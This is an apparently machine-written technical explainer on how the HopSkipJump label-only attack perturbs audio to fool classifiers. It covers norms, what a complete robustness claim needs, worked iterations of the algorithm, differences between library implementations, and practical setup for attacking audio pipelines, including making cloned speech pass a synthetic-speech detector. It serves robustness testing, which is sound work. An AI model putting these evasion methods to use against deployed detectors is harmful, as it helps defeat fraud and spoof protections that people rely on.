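# Testing audio classifiers with the HopSkipJump attack, and what norm-bounded robustness claims guarantee

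## Audio classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* is a form on which US local governments ask vendors to describe their AI products. Its completed example, which the coalition took from IBM, describes an audio classifier that "is not robust to the L-infinity and L2 norms for the HopSkipJump attack". An audio classifier is a model that takes a sound recording and returns one or more labels, such as "dog bark" or "synthetic speech". HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), is a method of changing a classifier's answer by altering the input slightly, using only the labels the classifier returns. L2 and L-infinity are norms, or ways of measuring the size of the alteration.

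The sentence is shorthand for a claim about how much someone must alter a recording to change its label. Its literal wording is odd, because a norm is a measure and nothing can be robust to a measure. To understand the claim, a reader needs to know how a recording becomes a list of numbers and how a classifier assigns a label to that list. The distance between two recordings is then ordinary geometry.

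### From sound to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Many classifiers work at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), which can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. In the common 16-bit format, every sample is a whole number from -32,768 to 32,767. Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz is therefore a vector with d = 160,000 dimensions, one for each sample. Engineers often give the level of a sound in dBFS, decibels relative to the largest value the format can hold (full scale). A sample at full scale has a level of 0 dBFS, each halving of the value lowers the level by about 6 dB, and a sample with the value 1 is at about -90 dBFS.

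Software often rescales audio samples before passing them to a model. TensorFlow's tutorial *Sound classification with YAMNet* uses a public network that recognises 521 kinds of sound. It loads a 6.73-second recording of a cat as 107,698 whole numbers and divides each by 32,767 so that they lie between -1 and 1. The sound stays the same, but any distance measured on the rescaled samples is 32,767 times smaller.

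Most classifiers then convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Designers usually group the frequencies into mel bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching how finely human hearing distinguishes pitch. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, define an audio classifier as a function from a grid of N frequency bands by T time frames to m numbers, one for each class. They test two networks, one with 128 mel bands and one with 64.

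Those m numbers are the scores, and the predicted class is usually the one with the highest score. YAMNet scores successive segments of a recording separately. The tutorial averages these scores over time and gets "Animal" for the cat recording.

The classifier in the factsheet follows the same pattern with an extra stage. According to IBM's *MAX Audio Classifier*, the code page for the model, it takes a 16-bit WAV file, keeps the first ten seconds (or repeats a shorter file until it fills ten), and returns the five highest of 527 classes with a probability for each. One network turns each second of sound into 128 numbers, and another classifies those numbers. For a sample recording of thunder, IBM shows "Rain" at 0.74, "Thunder" at 0.61, "Rain on surface" at 0.59, "Thunderstorm" at 0.58 and "Vehicle" at 0.35. These add up to far more than 1 because the model scores each class separately,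 since a recording can contain both rain and thunder. A test therefore has to define "the label". If it means the top class, an attacker can succeed by swapping "Rain" and "Thunder", even though the same five classes come back.

### Measuring a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. The perturbation is the sample-by-sample difference between the altered recording and the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attempts to make adversarial examples for a trained model as evasion attacks.

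The clause about the correct label is hard to put into mathematics, since only a listener can say whether a dog bark is still a dog bark. *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives two definitions of an adversarial example. The first is any input crafted to fool a neural network, which the slides describe as correct but hard to formalise. The second is any misclassified input within a distance epsilon of the original, which is easy to formalise but incomplete. Most research uses the second. Nicholas Carlini recalls that several papers before his own influential paper on attacks never defined "close". He thinks his paper, which included attacks for all the common norms, did much to make norms the standard.

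Two norms matter here. Write the perturbation as δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Then

- L2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), a measure of the perturbation's total energy;
- L-infinity distance: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single sample.

A recording of four samples is enough to show how they behave. Let the original be (1000, -2000, 2000, 0), and let a toy classifier add up the samples and return "knock" if the sum is below 1,020 and "silence" otherwise. The original adds up to 1,000, so it is a knock. Here are three perturbations of it:

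| Perturbation | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | New sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 1,010 | knock |
| (2, -4, 4, 8) | 10 | 8 | 1,010 | knock |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 1,020 | silence |

All three have the same L2 distance, and only one of them changes the label. The L-infinity distances differ by a factor of two, which is as far apart as they can be with four samples. In general

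‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality holds because the largest square is one of the terms under the root, and the right one holds because none of the d terms exceeds the largest. The left becomes an equality when the perturbation changes only one sample, and the right when it changes every sample by the same magnitude.

For the ten-second clip √d is 400, so the L2 distance can be up to 400 times the L-infinity distance. Moving every sample up or down by 1 at random, the smallest change the format allows, adds a hiss at about -90 dBFS, with an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 400. Moving a single sample by 400 adds one click, also with an L2 distance of 400. The L2 distance also grows with the length of the clip. For twenty seconds of the same hiss it is about 566, while the L-infinity distance stays at 1. An L2 figure for audio therefore means little without the duration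 and the sampling rate.

Neither norm accounts for how loud the original recording was. *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* (2023) proposes the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as a more natural measure for sound. The SNR compares the energy of the original, x, with the energy of the perturbation, δ, in decibels: 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂). For a given recording, the SNR determines the L2 distance, and vice versa. The toy recording has an L2 norm of 3,000, so a perturbation of L2 size 10 gives an SNR of 49.5 dB. If the recording had a tenth of the amplitude, the same perturbation would give 29.5 dB.

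### Norm balls, minimum distance and robust accuracy

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input under a given norm. The L2 ball is round, while the L-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each audio sample can change by up to ε in either direction regardless of the others.

The minimum adversarial distance is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. In the toy case, the attacker must raise the sum of the four samples by 20 to get "silence". Adding 5 to every sample does this at an L2 distance of 10, which is the minimum because any uneven split gives a larger distance. For example, (10, 10, 0, 0) gives about 14.1 and (20, 0, 0, 0) gives 20. Under L-infinity the minimum is 5, because raising every sample by less than 5 would raise the sum by less than 20.

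Robust accuracy measures robustness across a whole test set. *RobustBench*, a benchmark for image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, defines it as the fraction of test inputs for which the classifier predicts the correct class under every perturbation in an allowed set, typically a norm ball. Suppose a test set holds four clips. The classifier gets one wrong without any perturbation, and the other three have minimum L2 distances of 3, 10 and 40. Ordinary accuracy is 75%. Robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 5, because a perturbation within that limit can cause the clip at distance 3 to be misclassified, and 25% at ε = 20. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another common summary, the average or median of the minimum distances. If the misclassified clip counts as distance 0, the median here is 6.5.

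No formula gives these distances for a real network. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly over norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Testers instead run an attack and record the smallest successful perturbation it finds. That perturbation is at least as large as the true minimum, so any error makes the classifier look more robust than it is. If the attack on the clip at distance 10 found only a perturbation of size 25, the tester would count that clip as safe at ε = 20 and report robust accuracy as 50% when it is 25%.

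### The full form of a norm-bounded claim

A full robustness claim includes a test set, a norm ‖·‖ and a bound ε. The claim is that for every x in the test set and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the classifier gives x′ the same label as x. If all three parts are specified, one counterexample refutes the claim.

If a robustness claim doesn't specify the test inputs, a vendor who is shown a clip that fails can reply that the claim never covered it. If it doesn't specify the norm, "robust within 9" could be true or false of the toy recording, since it holds under L2 but not under L-infinity. If it doesn't include a rule for the label, nobody can say whether swapping "Rain" and "Thunder" counts as a failure.

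Omitting epsilon weakens a robustness claim more than omitting any other part. At ε = 0, any deterministic classifier is robust. At ε = 65,535, the largest possible difference between two 16-bit samples, the L-infinity ball around a recording contains every recording of the same length, so no classifier that gives different labels to two such recordings is robust. Carlini and colleagues note that a claim without stated conditions is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. The factsheet's sentence gives no epsilon, so on its own it is true of practically every audio classifier. The only information is in the table of distances below it.

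An epsilon also needs a unit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses 90% accuracy under L-infinity distortion with ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access, as an example of a complete claim. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, that epsilon is about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. On a waveform running from -1 to 1, it would let each sample move by about 1,016 steps of the 16-bit scale, but if the samples were stored as raw 16-bit integers, it would allow no change. Dettmer and colleagues instead use epsilon for the gain of a filter, so ε = 0.1 lets each frequency band grow or shrink by up to 10%.

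A fair test of a robustness claim uses only changes that the claim covers. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a developer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small L-infinity distance does not by itself disprove the claim, although it may well show that the claim has little practical use.

### What the attacker sees and wants

The model claim from 2018 also stated the attacker's access. Readers need to know this when the evidence for a claim is a failed attack, even though whether the label changes somewhere in a norm ball does not depend on the attacker.

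A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show the direction to nudge each sample to change the scores fastest. A score-based attacker lacks this access but receives the scores for each query, meaning one input submitted and one answer received. A decision-based attacker receives only the label. NIST classifies both score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box and lists HopSkipJump as decision-based. It reserves "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

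Attackers also differ in their goals. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered input that the classifier gives any label other than the true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y* beforehand and looks for an altered input that receives it. Chen and colleagues use the classifier's original answer in place of the true label, which makes no difference when that answer was correct. Hiding a gunshot from a detector is untargeted because any other label will do, whereas getting it labeled as fireworks is targeted. When a detector has only two classes, such as "real" and "synthetic", the two goals are the same.

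Any successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so the minimum distance for a targeted attack is at least as large as for an untargeted one, and in practice it is often much larger. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on an ImageNet image classifier with 1,000 queries per image and got a median L2 distance of 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones. With 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.84 and 10.95. In one audio comparison in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026), projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, succeeded 45.65% of the time untargeted and 12.63% targeted. A vendor who reports only targeted attacks can therefore make a classifier look much more robust than it is.

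An organisation that deploys a classifier usually keeps the model on its own servers and shows users only the label, because that is what users want. *MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of synthetic speech and background sound against an attacker who can submit files repeatedly but sees only the final label. Chen and colleagues call label-only access the most practical threat model. They try to keep the number of queries low because services may limit queries or block a run of very similar ones.

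Some outside attackers have more than labels to work with. IBM's classifier also returns probabilities, and IBM publishes the model files, so anyone can download them and run a white-box attack on their own computer. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) studies an attacker who never queries the target, so limiting queries offers no protection. Many otherwise unrelated audio systems use the same public CLAP models, networks trained on pairs of sounds and texts, to turn incoming sound into numbers. The attacker prepares the altered audio offline, with white-box access to the public CLAP model, and relies on the resulting error carrying over to the system built on it.

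## How HopSkipJump finds a small change from labels alone

Almost any small change to a recording of a dog bark leaves the classifier's label as "dog bark", so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell which change came closest to flipping the label. Labels are more informative at the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels, because a tiny change there can flip the label. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an input that is already on the wrong side of the boundary, usually a heavily altered one, and move it along the boundary towards the original.

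The method comes from image research, and the experiments below all use images. The algorithm treats both images and recordings as lists of d numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and one of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, which is close to the 160,000 numbers in a ten-second clip.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels. For an untargeted attack, it draws random pixel values until the classifier returns a label other than the original. For a targeted attack, it uses any image that the classifier puts in the target class.

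From there the attack takes a random walk. Each step begins with a small move in a random direction along a sphere centred on the original, so the distance to the original stays the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves slightly towards the original and checks again. Whenever a move brings back the correct label, the attack undoes it and draws a new direction.

The attack adjusts the lengths of the sideways and inward moves as it runs. A small enough patch of the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways moves. It shortens the inward moves when too many of them fail, and it has converged once the inward moves have shrunk to almost nothing.

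The Boundary Attack finds very small perturbations by trial and rejection. On ResNet-50, a standard classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value over 250 images. Two white-box attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ respectively. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries to the network for each adversarial example, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool needed 7 queries and 37 gradient computations, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each.

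The Boundary Attack needs so many queries largely because it discards information. If a sideways move brings back the correct label and the boundary is flat, the opposite move would have led deeper into the wrong-label region. A hundred such answers from one point would show the boundary's orientation fairly well. The Boundary Attack uses each answer only to keep or cancel one move and to update a success rate, then draws the next direction at random. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, attribute its inefficiency to this neglect of past queries.

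### From labels to a direction

HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues first released as "Boundary Attack++", keeps Boundary Attack's method of moving along the boundary from a poor starting point. It adds a batch of queries around one boundary point and combines the returned labels to estimate the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.

Let x be the original input. Let φ(z) be +1 if the classifier's label for an input z counts as a success for the attacker, and −1 if it does not. The value of φ(z) depends on a margin S(z), which the attacker cannot see. For an untargeted attack, S(z) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of x's original class. It is positive where the attack succeeds, negative where it fails, and zero on the boundary. At a boundary point, the gradient of S is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the successful side. HopSkipJump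 estimates that direction from φ alone.

An untargeted attack starts by blending the original with uniform random noise and raising the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from an input that the classifier already places in the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for such attacks. Section IV-D of the HopSkipJump paper swaps these two starting points, but section V, which describes the experiments, has them right.

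Starting from noise can also fail, because the classifier may give every noisy input the original label. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019) tries about 1,000 random inputs and then reports that it found no adversarial example. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* tries 100 by default and then returns the original input unchanged, so a tester who does not check the result's label would record a perturbation of size zero.

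With a starting point z, the attack looks for the boundary on the straight line between z and x. Every point on that line is a blend

αz + (1 − α)x,

where α = 1 gives z and α = 0 gives the original. (The convergence proof in the paper uses α for the weight of the original instead.) The attack queries the midpoint. If the label is still a success, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the interval, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search halves the interval in this way until it is shorter than a threshold θ, and keeps the upper end, so the result is always on the successful side. Call this point xₜ, where t counts the iterations. Chen and colleagues set

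θ = d^(−3/2).

For a 32 × 32 image this is about 1/170,000, which takes 18 queries. For a 224 × 224 image it takes 26.

Next comes the estimate. The attack draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the points xₜ + r·uᵢ, where r is a small probe size (the paper writes it δₜ). The basic estimate is

g = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + r·uᵢ) · uᵢ.

HopSkipJump reverses each vector that leads to a failure, then sums all the vectors. If the boundary is flat, every vector in the sum points towards the successful side. Their components along the boundary point in different directions and tend to cancel, while their components perpendicular to it add up.

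The batch grows with the iterations, as

Bₜ = 100√t,

so the attack uses 100 probes in the first iteration, 141 in the second and 500 in the 25th. Later estimates are therefore less noisy.

The probe size is

r = ‖z − x‖ / d,

where z is the point from which the last search began. This choice is a compromise. If r is too large, the boundary bends noticeably within the reach of the probes, and the labels no longer reflect its direction at xₜ. If r is too small, all the probes land on the same side, because the search stops slightly short of the boundary. The remaining gap is at most θ times the distance ‖z − x‖, or ‖z − x‖/d^(3/2). A random vector of length r in d dimensions has a component of only about r/√d in any given direction, and with r = ‖z − x‖/d that is also ‖z − x‖/d^(3/2). The probes are thus just long enough to reach across. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs,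 Chen and colleagues tried probes from a hundredth to a hundred times their proposed size, and the proposed size gave the best average match with the true gradient. (That appendix states the proposed size with an extra factor of ten.)

Even so, the labels in a batch are often unbalanced, since xₜ is slightly on the successful side. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the mean label φ̄ from each label φᵢ:

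ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) · uᵢ.

If 80 of 100 probes succeed, the mean label is 0.6, and subtracting it gives each success a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of −1.6. The average squared weight falls from 1 to 0.64, which removes about 36% of the variance in the estimate. The expected direction does not change, because the random vectors average to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance once the mean label is large compared with 1/√B, which is 0.1 for the first batch. If all the labels agree, every weight becomes zero, and both the Huawei and the Holistic AI code then use the plain average of the random vectors, which is close to a random direction.

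The attack now moves from xₜ in the direction v, which is ĝ scaled to length 1. The step has length

ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖ / √t.

If the new point is not a success, the attack keeps halving the step until it is. The step moves the input away from the boundary, often farther from the original input x than before. The next iteration searches back to the boundary along the line from the new point to x, and this search reduces the distance. Chen and colleagues compared this step rule with several others on CIFAR-10, including steps that shrink as 1/t and steps of constant length. Dividing by √t worked best, and constant steps did badly.

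The batches use most of the queries. With the searches included, 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations, and 25,000 for about fifty.

### One iteration by hand

In a simple example, each input has two values, (a, b), and the original is (0, 0). The classifier mislabels an input whenever 3a + 4b is at least 25. The boundary is a straight line whose nearest point to the original is (3, 4), so the minimum L2 distance is 5. The attacker doesn't know the rule or where the boundary is, and starts from (14, 2), which is mislabeled because 3a + 4b is 50.

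The search along the line to the original finds the boundary halfway, at (7, 1), which is 7.07 from the original. (Here the search runs until it is exact, and on a straight boundary the probe size makes no difference.) Now draw four probes:

| Probe direction | Change in 3a + 4b, per unit | Label φ | Weight after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +3 | +1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | +4 | +1 | 0.5 |
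| (−0.6, 0.8) | +1.4 | +1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −4.8 | −1 | −1.5 |

The attacker sees only the label column. Averaging the directions, weighted by their raw labels, gives (0.3, 0.6), which is about 10 degrees away from the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the mean label of 0.5 from each label first gives (0.47, 0.6), which is 1 degree off. Scaled to length 1, this estimate is (0.61, 0.79).

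In the first iteration √t is 1, so the step is as long as the current distance, 7.07. It leads to (11.34, 6.58), where 3a + 4b is about 60. This is a success, so the step does not need to be halved. The search back towards the original reaches the boundary at (4.70, 2.73), at a distance of 5.43. This iteration has removed about four-fifths of the excess over the minimum distance. A second iteration with a perfect direction would reduce the distance to 5.14.

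### The L-infinity version

To minimise the L-infinity distance, the attack has to change its geometry as well as the way it measures distance:

| | L2 version | L-infinity version |
|---|---|---|
| Moving z towards x | Blend all values: αz + (1 − α)x | Limit the change in each value to α |
| Search threshold θ | d^(−3/2) | d^(−2) |
| Step direction v | ĝ scaled to length 1 | +1 or −1 for each value, the sign of ĝ |
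| Distance in the formulas for r and ξₜ | L2 | L-infinity |

Using only the signs makes sense because, once the attack has moved one value by some amount, it can move all the others by the same amount without raising the L-infinity distance.

In the two-value example, the search from (14, 2) limits each change to α and reaches the boundary at (5.67, 2), where α = 5.67. The same four probes give the same labels, and both components of the estimate are positive, so the attack adds 5.67 to both values. The search back then limits both changes equally and stops at (3.57, 3.57). No closer point exists under L-infinity, so the attack has found the minimum in one iteration. The L2 distance of this point is 5.05, slightly more than the 5 of (3, 4), whose L-infinity distance is 4.

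### Differences between implementations

Two testers who both report using HopSkipJump may have used different formulas. Huawei's code uses the paper's thresholds. Holistic AI's code sets θ to 0.01/√d for L2 and 0.01/d for L-infinity, which shortens the search (16 queries instead of 26 for a 224 × 224 image under L2). Because the code calculates the probe size from θ, its probes are also longer, at 1% of the current distance regardless of dimension. The paper's formula gives a probe about 1,500 times shorter for that image. For the first iteration, both libraries instead use a probe of a tenth of the input range. Holistic AI notes in a comment that this follows Chen and colleagues' own code rather than their paper.

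The published algorithm finishes with a search back to the boundary, while Holistic AI's code stops after the outward step, so it may return a point farther from the original input than the boundary point it had just found. With the default of 50 iterations, the last step is up to 1/√50, or 14%, of the distance, and the reported distance can be too large by that much.

### How accurate the direction is in high dimensions

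With two values, four probes were plenty. With thousands of values the estimate is much worse. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. At a point exactly on a flat boundary, it reduces to

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2B)).

A cosine of 1 means the estimated direction is perfect, and 0 means it is useless. With the first batch of 100 probes, the formula gives 0.14 for a 32 × 32 image and 0.02 for a 224 × 224 image, which correspond to angles of about 82 and 89 degrees. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 1,600 probes for the small image and 79,000 for the large one.

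A direction that is 82 degrees off can still be useful early in the attack. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at distance 1 from the original input, and the current point is at distance 10. The first step has length 10 and, with a cosine of 0.14, moves the point 1.4 past the boundary and 9.9 sideways. If that sideways movement is at right angles to the existing sideways offset, as it nearly always is in high dimensions, the total offset grows from 9.9 to 14. The search back toward the original input then shrinks the whole perturbation by a factor of 2.4, so the distance falls from 10 to about 5.9.

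Close to the minimum, the same step increases the distance. From a distance of 1.1, a full-length step with the same cosine would end at about 1.4. Steps therefore need to get shorter and batches larger as the attack goes on. The two √t rules do this, but they do not guarantee progress in every iteration. Neither the published algorithm nor the two libraries undo an iteration that ends farther from the original, so a tester should save the smallest successful perturbation of the whole run.

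The attack also relies on getting the same label each time it submits the same input. One wrong label during the binary search can leave the point far from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed labels at random in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 0.006 with no false labels, 0.022 when 5% were false and 0.036 at 10%. Their variant, which estimates the noise and adds queries to compensate, stayed at 0.006.

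### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove that the L2 version converges if it uses the true gradient of S instead of the estimate. The proof assumes that S is smooth, that its gradient does not shrink to zero along the way, and that the steps have length ‖xₜ − x‖/t^q with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. Under these conditions, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from the original to xₜ approaches 1, so the line becomes perpendicular to the boundary. The step rule used in practice has √t, which corresponds to q = 1/2, so the proof does not cover this rule.

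A point where the line meets the boundary at a right angle is a stationary point, meaning that a very small move along the boundary does not reduce the distance to first order. The nearest adversarial example is a stationary point, but other points can be too. If the classifier in the two-value example also mislabels inputs for which 3a + 4b is −15 or less, the nearest mislabelled input is (−1.8, −2.4), at distance 3. An attack that starts from (14, 2) still converges to (3, 4), at distance 5, and the theorem's assumptions can all hold. A tester who takes 5 for the minimum would overstate the classifier's robustness by two-thirds.

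Real classifiers have several such points. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, and the runs settled in two different places at similar distances from it. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack may get stuck in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Running the attack from several starting points and keeping the smallest change is an easy precaution, but it can't rule out a smaller change at a point that no run reached.

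A separate theorem concerns the estimated direction. If xₜ is exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected value of the estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²r²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how fast the gradient of S can change from one place to another. As the probe size r shrinks to zero, this bound goes to 1, so the estimate is asymptotically unbiased. The factor d² is the reason for dividing the probe size by d, since the two then cancel and the bound no longer depends on the dimension. "Expected value" here means the average over infinitely many probes. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 82-degree errors above, which come from the small size of an actual batch.

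None of these results guarantees that HopSkipJump will find a small perturbation within a given number of queries. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) note in *Contract And Conquer* that black-box attacks usually have no guarantee of finding an adversarial example for a particular model.

The attack can also work where the assumptions fail. Chen and colleagues tried it on a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, that read MNIST digits after converting every pixel to black or white. Such a model has no useful gradient. Against the more robust of two versions of this classifier, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000.

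### The image experiments of 2019

The main experiments compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, an attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Opt measures the distance to the boundary along each trial direction by binary search, which takes several queries, while a HopSkipJump probe takes one.

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of three collections of small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and 100 from ImageNet, spread over ten classes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and each attack had at most 25,000 queries per image. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet classifiers:

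| Images | Queries | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.21 | 2.34 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 33.60 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 2.30 | 31.95 | 13.91 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 5.26 |

Dividing an L2 distance by √d gives the typical change per pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 corresponds to about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet, 9.75 corresponds to about 6.4 steps and 0.84 to about half a step.

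On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median change is a fifth the size of the Boundary Attack's after 1,000 queries, about an eleventh after 5,000 and half after 20,000. The gap narrows between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so HopSkipJump's advantage seems to come more from speed than from finding better points on the boundary. Under L-infinity, the CIFAR-10 medians after 1,000 queries were 0.023 for HopSkipJump and 0.127 for the Boundary Attack, or about 6 and 32 steps on a 0–255 brightness scale. Later attacks need even fewer queries, including one by Xu and colleagues that outperformed 13 others.

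Chen and colleagues also compared HopSkipJump with white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to get about as close to the original image as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which averaged an L2 distance of 0.33. On ImageNet, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack reached 0.96. Only the untargeted version of HopSkipJump matched that distance, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, while the targeted version did not match it within 25,000.

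On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had not converged even at 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on the dimension of the input and the smoothness of the boundary. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, the median distance for the same classifier fell almost twelvefold, so a distance reported without its query count could make that classifier look either fragile or fairly robust.

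## Setting up the attack on an audio classifier

Software written for images can run HopSkipJump on a recording, but the tester must choose what the input values represent, where the search starts and when it stops. Each choice can make the reported distance several times larger or smaller.

### Waveform or spectrogram

An outsider who submits sound files controls only the waveform. A test of a deployed classifier should therefore perturb the waveform and pass every query through the whole pipeline, including any resampling, trimming and conversion to a spectrogram.

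Many published attacks perturb the spectrogram instead of the waveform. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, ran the Boundary Attack on spectrograms of three-second speech clips, each a grid of 128 by 261 numbers. Accuracy on German recordings fell from 91% to below about 6.5%. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, attacked environmental sound classifiers using grids of 128 by 128. A grid that size has 16,384 numbers, compared with 88,200 in a four-second waveform at 22,050 Hz, and a smaller input makes the search easier. Attacking the spectrogram also tests the network separately from the preprocessing.

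However, a changed spectrogram may not match any real recording. The frames overlap, so most audio samples contribute to more than one column, and no change to the sound can alter just one column. An attack that edits the cells independently ignores this. It also measures distance in spectrogram energy, which is a poor guide to the size of the change in the waveform. Perturbing the waveform may be the stronger attack. Facchinetti and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Poellabauer, who found that waveform perturbations were smaller and more effective than perturbations of the extracted features.

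Esmaeilpour and colleagues had less success with waveforms. Their attacks on networks that read raw audio reduced performance by 30% on average, and multiplying an adversarial waveform by a small random number restored the correct label. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any further change can undo it. Since changing the volume can undo the attack, a tester should keep it fixed. If the service adjusts the level of incoming audio, the function that the attack queries should include that step.

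### Amplitude scale and clipping

The attack needs the lowest and highest values that an audio sample can take. It draws its starting noise from this range and clips every altered recording to it. The range depends on whether the software has rescaled the samples to between −1 and 1.

If the tester does not set the range, some libraries estimate it. HEART (2024), an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), uses the smallest and largest values in the data it receives. For a quiet recording that peaks at 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, the starting noise also stays within 1,000 and may be too weak to change the label. If the tester submits several clips together, the loudest one sets the range for all, so the result for one clip depends on the others.

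If the pipeline pads short clips with silence, the attack can change the padding, which an outsider may be unable to do. To prevent this, the tester can perturb the clip before the padding step or use a mask, an option in HEART that marks the samples the attack must not change.

### Targeted or untargeted

An untargeted attack is the natural default when any wrong answer does harm. In a system with many classes, a targeted attack makes sense when one wrong label matters most, such as "genuine speech" for a cloned voice.

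Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. In the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, the untargeted attack reduced the average change to 4 of 255 brightness steps within 1,000 queries for 70% to 90% of the small photographs. The targeted attack took 2,000 to 5,000 queries. If a tester gives both attacks the same number of queries, part of the difference in distance comes from stopping the targeted attack too early.

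### The starting sound

Full-range noise is a reasonable starting point for an untargeted attack on, say, a recording of a dog bark, since few classifiers will give the noise the same label. It works poorly for a targeted attack, which has to start from a recording that already gets the target label. By default, HEART draws up to 100 noise recordings to find one. But a classifier with hundreds of classes will probably give all 100 the same few labels, because it barely distinguishes one burst of full-range noise from another.

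Starting from a real recording of the target class, cut to the same length, avoids this. HEART accepts such a recording, and *Decision-based attacks*, from the documentation for an older version of the Foolbox library, recommends this option especially for targeted attacks. If the search stops early, the result is still close to a mixture of the two recordings, so the starting sound also affects what a listener hears. A tester who runs several starts per clip can use noise for some and real sounds with other labels for the rest.

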